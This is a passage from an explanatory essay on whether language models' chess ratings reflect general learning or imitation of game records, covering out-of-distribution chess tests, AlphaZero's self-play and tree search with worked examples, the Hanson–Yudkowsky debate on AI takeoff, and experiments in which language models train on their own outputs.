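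|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Random pieces | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

The illegal moves are the most damaging evidence. A bishop moves the same way on every board, so a player who has mastered the rules shouldn't start breaking them because the pieces are in unusual places. Even after Pleiss and colleagues removed the illegal moves from the comparison, the older GPT models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning) did no better on the random boards than a player choosing legal moves at random. Average loss on those boards fell by only about 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, compared with about 70% each time in familiar positions.

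The table's results have several limitations. Almost half of Claude's illegal moves were answers that the researchers' program couldn't read as moves, although the overall pattern held with a second notation. The random boards are also harder. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that never made an illegal move, lost about 4 centipawns per move in its best group of positions and 54 in its worst. No humans took the test, so we can't tell how much worse a club player's moves would be on the random boards.

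Reasoning matters more than any of these. Gemini 3 Flash gains over 1,500 points on ChessBenchLLM between minimal and medium effort, so its results at the lowest setting are a poor measure of its best play. Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 at moderate effort, and its average loss on the random boards fell by 65%, from about 846 to 299. That is still equivalent to giving away a knight or bishop on every move. In familiar positions, the loss fell by 77%, to 12.

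Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies what a model has memorised, because the relative gain was smaller and took much more reasoning. That seems too strong. A model that only retrieved old games more efficiently would have little to retrieve for a board with randomly scattered pieces, yet GPT-5 removed almost two thirds of its losses on such boards.

Karvonen's experiments suggest another reason why models play badly in strange positions. When each game began with 20 random moves, the larger network's win rate against the weakest Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen then added a "skill vector" to the network's activity, pushing it towards the pattern typical of games between strong players, and the win rate rose to 43.2%. The network could evidently play these positions much better than it had. Karvonen guesses that it inferred from the random opening that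 the players were weak, and so predicted weak moves.

A narrow imitator can pass this kind of test too, which is a problem for the optimists. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on more than 500 million positions, each labelled with the move Stockfish preferred. They first removed every position that can only arise after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as one with three white queens. The network still made legal moves 97.2% of the time on boards with too many pieces of one type, and 90.2% of the time on boards with up to 15 white knights. The network can only choose chess moves, yet it kept to the rules on odd boards far more reliably than Gemini or Claude did without much reasoning.

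The quality of its moves fell more. Mészáros and colleagues tested it on starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns so that players can't rely on memorised openings. The network picked Stockfish's first choice 22.7% of the time, compared with 56.3% in ordinary positions. With about 20 legal first moves, random guessing would match Stockfish around 5% of the time. So some of what it had learned carried over to shuffled boards, but much of its strength depended on familiar ones. With the extra knights, it matched Stockfish just 2% of the time. In full games of Chess960, it was weaker than engines that search, though the gap was smaller when it played Lichess users.

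Networks trained to imitate games also learn shortcuts. The blogger Prince describes a small network that trained on about 16 million game records in which a plus sign followed every check. When researchers removed the plus sign, the network chose an illegal move almost 40% of the time in positions where the king was in check. It had learned to react to the symbol at least as much as to the attack on the king. This result comes from a personal blog, so it deserves less weight than the others, but it suggests that a network can have an accurate internal board and still rely on the plus sign to recognize check.

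### Did training in reasoning help?

The evidence for general ability would be stronger if a model improved at chess after training on something else. Developers teach models to reason largely with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. If that training also improved a model's chess, imitation of chess games couldn't explain the improvement.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) offers some evidence that reasoning matters. Its test has 3,500 questions of five kinds, arranged roughly in the order people learn chess: the rules and the state of the board, patterns such as pins and forks, short tactical puzzles, judging which side stands better, and choosing the human comment that fits a position. GPT-5 with reasoning scored highest in October 2025, at 79.3%. It answered 97% of the questions about rules correctly, but only 40% of those that required picking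 Stockfish's evaluation from five options, where guessing would give 20%.

Someone who had learned by copying strong players, absorbing thousands of good games without study, would probably have a feel for who is winning but be vague about exactly which moves are legal. GPT-5 looks more like a careful beginner who applies the rules step by step. Much of that depends on its reasoning, and its score fell to 44.0% with reasoning switched off. Across the models that Wen and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 14.7 percentage points on average. Stating where each piece stood also raised scores considerably, so part of the difficulty lay in reading the compressed line of text that describes a position.

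Switching reasoning on and off shows that reasoning helps while a model is answering. It doesn't show how the model learned to reason well about chess, which its developers may have included in its training. To find out, someone would have to train copies of one model on mathematics alone and test their chess before and after.

*ChessArena* (2025) describes experiments in which models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on mathematics only, code only and various mixtures with chess. But its analysis of generalisation covers transfer from chess to other skills. Training on chess improved results on logic puzzles and a mathematics competition, and adding chess to the mixture helped with programming. These results are weak evidence that the skills have something in common, but they leave open whether training on mathematics improves chess.

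The ratings are mixed evidence on whether better general reasoning improves chess. In LLM Chess, the reasoning models far outperformed the others, but they were also newer and differed in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap. On ChessBenchLLM, GPT-5.5 rated some 800 points below o3, a model a year older, which should not have happened if better general reasoning reliably produced better chess.

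Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train language models on chess, but the models have improved less than they have in mathematics. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), models with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on about 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles and stopped improving well below expert level. The researchers suspected that the models hadn't learned enough about chess in pretraining for reinforcement learning to build on. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a similar limit on move quality, although reinforcement learning reduced illegal moves and stopped the model from announcing checkmates that weren't on the board.

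These results suggest that pretraining on chess teaches a model what good moves look like, and that reasoning lets it check them, so that it refers to fewer pieces that aren't on the board and makes fewer illegal moves. If that is right, the best current models' ratings come partly from a fairly general reasoning skill and partly from training on game records. Nobody outside the companies that make the models can measure the proportions.

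### What a rating says about ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, and argues that intelligence is the latter. This distinction applies directly to step 3. A developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice data. Chollet therefore measures how well a system performs in situations that differ from its experience, relative to the prior knowledge and experience it needed. On this view, a rating of 1,800 is much more impressive after a hundred games than after ten million.

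A person who plays ten games a day for ten years will play about 36,500. Karvonen's network trained on 16 million games, about 440 times as many, to become somewhat stronger than Stockfish's weakest level. People also learn from books and teachers, so the comparison isn't exact, but no plausible correction would close the gap. We can't make even this rough comparison for GPT-4, because OpenAI disclosed how it filtered the model's training games but not how many there were.

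Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, shows how little we can conclude from a score without this information. Tang trained KinGPT, a tiny language model with 25 million adjustable values, only on 13.4 million chess positions and their best moves, almost all taken from Lichess puzzles. It solved 74.5% of a set of puzzles that ask for checkmate in one to three moves. ChessGPT, a model over a hundred times larger that was trained on chess games, commentary and websites, solved 16.1%. In a comparison that required a different sample of puzzles, KinGPT also beat the model from *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), which has 4 billion values, writes out its reasoning and outperforms most of the big companies' models on puzzles. When Tang instead trained a version of KinGPT on some 55,000 positions from engine games, it found the right move 2.2%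 of the time. KinGPT can't do anything except chess puzzles. Tang believes that larger models also solve puzzles largely by matching patterns, but KinGPT's results prove only that pattern matching is enough for a high score.

We can express the same point with probabilities. Suppose that, before seeing a model's rating, someone gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that the model is a general learner and 80% to the alternative that it merely imitates game records. Suppose also that a general learner would reach the observed rating with probability 0.8 and an imitator with probability 0.6. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

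(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.8 / 0.6) = 0.25 × 1.33 ≈ 0.33

Odds of 0.33 to 1 correspond to a probability of 25%. The rating raises the estimate by only five percentage points, because an imitator would have been nearly as likely to achieve that rating.

Someone in September 2023 who believed that OpenAI's models had seen hardly any chess might have given an imitator only a 0.1 chance of playing at 1,800. The ratio is then 8, which raises the same 20% prior to 67%. Given that belief, Carlini's surprise was reasonable. OpenAI's disclosure three months later made imitation a far better explanation of the models' play, without changing anyone's estimate of how well they played.

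Collecting more ratings won't solve this, because every leaderboard measures the same skill, which would show up whether the model had acquired it by imitation or in some more general way. Treating ten leaderboards as separate evidence, each with a ratio of 1.33, would wrongly raise 20% to about 82%. Telling the two explanations apart requires tasks on which an imitator would probably fail, such as learning an unfamiliar game from its rules.

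## How did AlphaZero get from random play to superhuman chess?

DeepMind trained AlphaZero on no human games, so its skill at chess can't have come from imitation. It began with random moves and overtook Stockfish within hours. According to step 4 of the argument, language models should do something similar, so it matters what made AlphaZero improve.

DeepMind first used AlphaZero's method in AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described that program in October 2017. That December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reported fuller tests.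 All three papers describe nearly the same procedure. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them, and training then brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices.

### The network and the search

The network takes in a chess position and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, including the last few moves, and f is the network. The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Before training, the network's adjustable values are random, so both outputs are useless.

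AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move rather than simply playing the move its network rates most probable. During training, each search used 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't visited. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the running average of every move along the line, reversing the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

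At each position on the way, the simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after move a from position s. AlphaZero sets Q(s,a) to 0 for a move with no visits, according to the Leela Chess Zero developers' *Alphazero Primer*. P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c determines how much the search explores.

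The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so the search results gradually outweigh the network's initial estimate. It also grows slowly for any move that isn't being visited, so the search eventually tries even unlikely moves. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines that pay out 60% and 40% of the time. The search keeps playing the worse machine, but that machine's share of plays falls towards zero.

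When the simulations are over, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities:

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s,b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all moves b. The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches 0, the most visited move's probability approaches 1.

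### An example with three moves

Suppose a player has three candidate moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Move C is a sacrifice that looks bad, but the network gives a high value to the position that follows. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1, every one through B returns −0.1 and every one through C returns 0.4. Let c be 1, and let the first simulation go to A, the move with the highest probability.

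The search starts by following the network's preferences. After ten simulations A has eight visits, B has two and C has none. The formula then gives

A: 0.1 + 0.6 × √10 / 9 ≈ 0.311

B: −0.1 + 0.3 × √10 / 3 ≈ 0.216

C: 0 + 0.1 × √10 / 1 ≈ 0.316

so the eleventh simulation tries C and finds the value of 0.4. That raises C's score to about 0.57, and the next 14 simulations go there too. After 100 simulations, A has 19 visits, B has 5 and C has 76. The network would have played the best move one time in ten, and the search plays it about three times in four.

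*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) explains why visit counts work so well as a new set of probabilities. Visit counts approximate the distribution that maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from the network's original probabilities, and the penalty shrinks as the number of simulations grows. Frankston and Howard give a formula for this distribution. In the example, the formula gives 19% for A, 6% for B and 75% for C, almost exactly what the visits gave.

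### How training repeats the gain

To produce training data, the program plays whole games against itself, running a search for every move on both sides. It varies the games by mixing random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search and picking moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. When a game ends, the rules determine its result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. The program then stores every position from the game with the search's probabilities π and the result z.

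Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the network's prediction. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. In the third, θ stands for all the network's adjustable values and k is a small constant. This term discourages extreme values, which helps prevent the network from just memorising its games.

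In the three-move example, the second term is 1.91 before training and falls to 0.67, its minimum, if the network learns to reproduce the search's probabilities exactly. The next search then starts from those better probabilities. Running another 100 simulations with the same assumed values gives this:

| Move | Value | Network at first | First search, and network after training | Second search |
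|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 60% | 19% | 4% |
| B | −0.1 | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| C | 0.4 | 10% | 76% | 95% |
| Average value of the move played | | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

With fixed values the average could never exceed 0.4, so the gains would soon stop. In real training the values also change, because the first term of the loss moves them toward the results of finished games. More accurate values help the next search find better moves, which produce better games to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same loop in MuZero, a later DeepMind program, where search improves the network and the improved network then guides a better search.

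At first, almost all the reliable information comes from the ends of games, where the rules determine the result. What the network learns there helps it evaluate slightly earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening. In the sample games that Silver and colleagues published from AlphaGo Zero, the program grabbed stones like a human beginner after three hours of training. After 19 hours its play showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive, and after 70 hours its games were complex and balanced.

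### What it took, and how strong the result was

AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours and played 44 million games, or about 1,360 per second. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. Some 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, generated the games. This took 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip. A few dozen newer TPUs trained the network.

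In test games at one second per move, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training. It then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. According to a 2017 blog post on the match, *Truth From Zero?*, Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, no library of openings, no tables of solved endgames and too little memory for its 64 processor threads. *Truth From Zero?* also points out that a score of 64 to 36 equals a lead of only about 100 rating points.

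The 2018 tests addressed most of these complaints. Silver and colleagues gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on the same number of processor cores as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest. By the Elo formula, this result equals a lead of only about 50 points, because draws are common at this level. AlphaZero also won clearly against a version of Stockfish with a strong library of openings. In these games AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish.

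Much of this strength disappears when the network has to play without searching. Silver and colleagues measured the difference for AlphaGo Zero, and Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did so for two chess programs:

| Program | Network's likeliest move | Move with the best value | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 |
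| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go and chess ratings come from different pools, so they can be compared only within a row. AlphaGo Zero's rating drops by 2,130 points without search. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The chess programs used 400 simulations per move in this test, far fewer than AlphaZero used against Stockfish, so the table understates how much search added in that match.

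Ruoss and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the language model behind Slatton's rating of 1,800. It earned a rating of 1,755 against other programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 56.1% for AlphaZero's network when it played its most likely move without search. By these rough measures, a language model trained on human text chose moves about as well as the network inside a superhuman program. This may be a sign that a modest rating doesn't rule out a superhuman system, but AlphaZero's network also supplied position values to a fast search, and the combination beat Stockfish.

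Later networks depend less on search while playing. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a newer Leela Chess Zero network, as grandmaster-level even when it plays its most likely move without searching. In the study's own test, BT4 won 5–0 against a human rated above 2,100, which is consistent with that description but doesn't prove it. BT4 still owes its skill to search in training, because the Leela project trains its networks by AlphaZero's method.

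### Why self-play worked

AlphaZero started without any chess strategy, but it had the exact rules. The search used them to list the legal moves, work out the position after each one, and recognise and score the end of a game, so every line it examined was legal. If the program had sometimes misplaced a piece, the search's averages would have included positions that could never arise, and the network would have trained on the errors. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves for itself, so programmers don't always have to supply the rules to the search. The predictions still have to be good enough for the search to improve on the network.

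The rules also determined every result automatically, without a human judge. Human Go players stop when they agree on who owns which territory, and the usual scoring isn't well defined before then, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with a scoring system that works for any final position. For chess, they counted games that went on too long as draws.

Playing against itself gave AlphaZero an equally strong opponent at every stage of training. A beginner that played only Stockfish would lose every game, so the first term of the loss function would teach the network to predict defeat in every position, without showing which moves were better. When the players are equally strong, the result depends on the moves they choose, so the network can learn from it which moves are better.

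Earlier chess programs had also learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues list several, including Meep, which beat human international masters (the title below grandmaster) in 13 of 15 games, and Giraffe, which reached a similar standard. These programs learned only to evaluate positions, using features designed by people, and a conventional search chose their moves. AlphaZero's network also learned from its search which moves to consider, and it trained on a far larger scale.

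AlphaZero could play 44 million training games because each one took little computer time. Nobody could have produced that many if each had required a laboratory experiment or an hour of an expert's time. Computing power still limited Rigaux and Kashima, who in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* tried similar training at Kyoto University with up to eight graphics processors. They had to use much smaller networks, and they trained each design only once because training and evaluating it took almost a week.

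### What this means for step 4

AlphaGo Zero's development also shows how little the starting level mattered. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught version overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

A program that starts from human games can still become superhuman. AlphaGo Master, a closely related Go program, first learned from human games, then trained by the same self-play method, and beat top professionals 60–0. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89 games to 11, but that result doesn't show how much the human games contributed to Master's loss, because Master, unlike Zero, also used hand-designed features.

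The training loop took these programs past human level, and it worked from a random start as well as from a skilled one. A player's rating at one moment doesn't show whether it will become superhuman. AlphaZero must have passed through a rating of about 1,800 on its way from random play to beating Stockfish, and it kept improving because its training continued. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was also rated about 1,800 in 2023, and its rating is no higher three years later because playing games doesn't change the model.

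Step 4 also uses the word "general" misleadingly. According to that step, general learners pass human level when they practise against themselves, but AlphaZero's training method was the general part. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go. Rigaux and Kashima point out that a network trained this way for Go on the standard 19 × 19 board can't play on a 13 × 13 one. A language model is general in almost the opposite sense, because one trained network handles many tasks. That doesn't mean the model has a procedure for getting better at any of them, and whether developers can add one is a separate question.

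DeepMind's own claims were fairly careful on this point. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggested that the method might master any game of perfect information, where both players can see everything. They added that AI systems often fail "when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

### The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about how suddenly AI might advance, in exchanges collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected broad abilities to require a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which a whole economy of firms would supply, so no single project could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter much more.

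AlphaGo Zero looked to Yudkowsky like evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program had become stronger. It was also simpler than its predecessors, and one laboratory had built it without relying on a market of suppliers. The speed surprised even Yudkowsky, who wrote that he had lost money betting against it. Specialists had also underestimated the original AlphaGo. According to Plaat (2026) in *Learning to Play*, they had expected Go programs to need at least another ten years to reach grandmaster level.

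Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that the real world, unlike Go, is full of facts that are hard to learn. He answered that humans needed centuries to learn Go even though nothing about the game was hidden from them. He doubted that the need for facts would slow down a machine that could learn so much faster.

Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, a standard method for making predictions from data. AlphaGo Zero added one more, and Hanson had never said there would be no more. He doubted that a few such tools would ever be enough for a system as broad as the economy. In his experience, most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He therefore considered one program built mainly around one tool to be weak evidence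 either way. Some readers found this too dismissive, since the same kinds of neural network had recently transformed image recognition and video-game playing.

Hanson's argument about AlphaGo Zero itself seems stronger than Yudkowsky's. The program shows how fast a simple method can improve when the rules are exact and both practice and results are easy to get. Yudkowsky's point about speed holds under those conditions, but few parts of the economy meet them, and a Go program can't show how much harder learning becomes without them.

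Language models are better evidence on the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky, because a fairly simple design, trained on enough text, turned out to be useful for many tasks. Hanson had expected broad abilities to need much more complexity. He was still unworried in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI. Yudkowsky has since written that producing systems that generalise took even less complexity than he had argued it would. But he also said that this had weakened one part of his old picture. If more computing power alone can take a system to human level or somewhat beyond, the world might spend some time with systems that are very capable but not superintelligent.

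## Can a language model improve itself as AlphaZero did?

Queen, a chess model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained at Princeton, is the closest a language model has come to AlphaZero's loop. It explains a position in ordinary written English and then names its move. Over seven rounds of training on explanations built from its own analysis, its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, just below the median Lichess grandmaster's 2,730. Six months earlier, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words.

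### How Queen's training loop works

The Princeton team started from SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training. They connected it to a Leela Chess Zero network so that the language model could use the network's internal activity while it wrote. They trained the connection on questions a program could answer, such as which piece stands on a square or which captures would be possible after a given series of moves. Then they paid about $650 for GPT-5.6 Sol to explain 15,000 positions, threw out the explanations that recommended illegal or bad moves, and trained the model on about 8,400 of the rest. This version had the rating of 1,782.

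Each round of the loop then goes as follows:

1. The team collects about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish.
2. The model explains each position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish judges all three to be mistakes, Stockfish's own choice replaces the worst one.
3. The model analyses the three positions that those moves lead to. If it recommends a mistake in one of them, the program starts again from that position, and gives up after five attempts.
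4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, with instructions to add nothing of its own.
5. A filter finds the first move at which the new explanation's main line departs from the old one's. It discards the new explanation if Stockfish considers its move worse.
6. The model trains on the explanations that remain, usually around 250,000.

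Suppose the model's first choice is to capture a pawn. When it analyses the position after the capture from the opponent's side, it may find a fork that it had missed. The merged explanation then rejects the capture because of the fork, and training on that explanation teaches the model to find the fork from the original position. AlphaZero's network learned from its tree search in much the same way. The restarts in step 3 are meant to find useful training positions, which are those the model gets wrong even though it analyses the positions one move later correctly.

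| Round | Rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,782 | – |
| 1 | 2,024 | +242 |
| 2 | 2,187 | +163 |
| 3 | 2,346 | +159 |
| 4 | 2,539 | +193 |
| 5 | 2,434 | −105 |
| 6 | 2,559 | +125 |
| 7 | 2,697 | +138 |

The fall in the fifth round may be luck. If every version played the same 32 games that the team gave to Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol, a player rated 2,539 should score about 18 points and one rated 2,434 about 15.5. Each rating would have a standard error of about 85 rating points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 120, so a fall of 105 would not be unusual even if the model had not got worse. Likewise, no single round proves that the model improved. But chance can't explain the total gain of 915 rating points, which is about six times its standard error.

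### What Queen borrowed

AlphaZero had only the rules of chess, while Queen had a Leela network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes how networks of this family train on games between copies of a Leela network that used tree search. Queen's loop also relied on Stockfish at nearly every step, to find mistakes, supply a good move when the model had none, decide which explanations to keep, and provide the numerical evaluation in each one.

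The team tested how much the Leela network mattered by training a version without it, which received a written list of piece positions instead. This version lost all 32 games. The Elo formula gives no finite rating to a player who scores nothing, so the 514 that the team assigned is only a convention. In tactical puzzles, this version found an acceptable first move 9.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the version with the network. Leaving out the training on board questions hurt performance just as much.

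The team made this comparison before the loop began, because generating the data for each round takes a lot of compute. So nobody knows whether the loop could have improved a model without the Leela network, though large gains seem unlikely. The method works only if the model evaluates the next position more accurately than the current one, and even the full model initially made so many mistakes that the first round produced only 150,000 usable explanations.

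GPT-5.6 Sol was not needed for improvement. In one variant, the team replaced its explanations with sentences that a program assembled from chess features and engine analysis. That variant started at 2,115 and reached 2,432, 2,476 and 2,497 in the next three rounds. It started well ahead of Queen but gained only 65 points in its last two rounds, while Queen gained 322 in the same two.

Queen does more than copy Leela's preferred move and invent a justification for it. The team tested 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and Queen chose a different move from Leela's in 538 of them. In such positions, though, a different choice does little harm. Queen still plays worse than the Leela network alone.

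Queen is good evidence that a language model can gain hundreds of points by training on its own analysis while a much stronger program checks the moves. But most of the knowledge was already in the system's Leela network, and the training loop taught the language model to use it and put it into words. AlphaZero, by contrast, became stronger than anything it had learned from. Its method also still takes far less computing if the only goal is strong chess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network with 6 million parameters, about 1/600 of Queen's size, which trained from random values for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. On the paper's own rating scale, the network reached 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

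### Rewards and search without the loop

Other researchers have tried parts of AlphaZero's method separately. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* took the reward and left out the search. The researchers trained two Qwen models and a Llama model by reinforcement learning on puzzle positions. For each position, the model writes several answers, and training makes an answer more likely in proportion to

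A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If all the answers earn the same reward, A is zero and the model learns nothing from that position. This is a serious problem when only the single best move earns a reward. A model that finds this move 2% of the time and gets eight attempts will miss every time in 85% of positions. Two of the three models did indeed fail completely with this reward.

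The researchers therefore also tried a graded reward, in which a chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations estimated the chance of winning after each move. This generally worked better, but all the models levelled off at solving 25–30% of puzzles. In the test by Ruoss and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5%. Training the models first on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 didn't help them get past 25–30%, and it made the Llama model worse.

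The researchers concluded that the models knew too little chess to benefit much from a reward. Given a position and up to five moves, the original models never wrote down the resulting position correctly. Asked to pick the better of two moves, the instruction-trained versions were right 52–54% of the time, barely better than chance. Queen's results fit this explanation, since it correctly answered 96% of questions about legal moves and threats in future positions before its loop began. But the researchers tested only small models from 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always names a legal move, so the same kind of training might improve it much more.

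*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* gives the more optimistic answer that reinforcement learning works for chess after suitable training on explanations derived from an engine. But its model lost all 32 games that the Princeton team had it play.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an AlphaZero-style tree search using a network with a language model's design. They trained the network, which has 2.7 billion parameters, only on text about board games. Given a position, it writes out the legal moves and the chance of winning after each one. It can also write the position that a move leads to, so the search could use the network instead of a program containing the rules. Even on randomly generated boards, the network got the next position right 99.6% of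 the time.

Without search, Schultz and colleagues' language model had a rating of 2,923 on a scale anchored to chess engines. Its rating rose to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000. They also trained a version to write out a small search tree as text before choosing a move, and it played better the more text it was allowed to write. So a language model can make good use of search, but this one learned from an existing engine and not from its own results, because Stockfish supplied both the win chances in its training data and the evaluations in the search trees. The researchers name this dependence on engines as a limitation, and say that nobody yet knows how to build a good equivalent of those win chances for general conversation.

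### Why training on one's own output stops working

The main objection to self-improving language models rests on that missing equivalent. AlphaZero could learn from the result of every game, but a language model that writes an essay or a plan gets no such result. It can still improve somewhat by picking out its best outputs and training on them, because it then produces at once what used to take several attempts or a long chain of reasoning. After a few rounds, though, nearly all its outputs are of that quality, and the model has no signal for which are better than the rest. Further training makes it repeat itself and reinforces its errors.

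This happened in an experiment with a system called R-Zero. One copy of a language model writes mathematics problems and another copy solves them. Nobody supplies the answers, so the solver tries each problem several times and the system treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can help at first. Suppose a model gets a problem right 60% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The majority of nine attempts is then right 73% of the time, so training on the majority answer improves the model. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, and training makes the model worse. Once the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong, the vote adds nothing.

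Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and started to decline in round 9. They also measured how much new material each round contained:

C = (average loss on this round's text) − (average loss on the last round's text)

The loss is measured with a small language model trained only on the previous round's text, so C is high when the new text contains patterns that the old text lacked. C fell to zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues use C to decide when to stop training, which prevents the later decline in accuracy but doesn't give the model anything new to learn.

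Gains from other methods also shrink after about three rounds. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a model trained for six rounds gained little after the third. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that a mathematics model's score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% over three rounds of training on its own answers. Further rounds brought small gains or losses.

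Queen kept improving for longer, perhaps because Stockfish checked its moves in every round. Nothing checked its explanations, which were weaker than its play. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged how well the explanations used chess concepts, it gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30, although Queen's chess rating is nearly 500 points higher. Bhaskar and colleagues think that invented motifs can pass from one round's explanations into the next.

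The objection needs one amendment, because the outside information doesn't have to come from marking the answers. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote short Python programs and predicted what they would print. In some runs, a program could enter the training data only if it ran without an error and printed the same thing twice. In others, anything readable could enter. Depending on the run, the model was rewarded either for matching Python's actual output or for agreeing with its own other answers. It started at about 14% accuracy.

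| Programs admitted | Reward for | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that passed the check | Matching Python | 71% |
| Only those that passed the check | Agreeing with itself | 67% |
| Any | Matching Python | 0.2% |
| Any | Agreeing with itself | 0.7% |

With good problems, the model learned even without anyone marking its answers. Without the check, it failed even with perfect marking, because the training data filled with programs whose output varied from run to run. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every program has exactly one output. In that language, accurate marking without the check kept the model at roughly its starting level, while rewarding agreement made it worse. Chess resembles the tiny language because every finished game has exactly one result.

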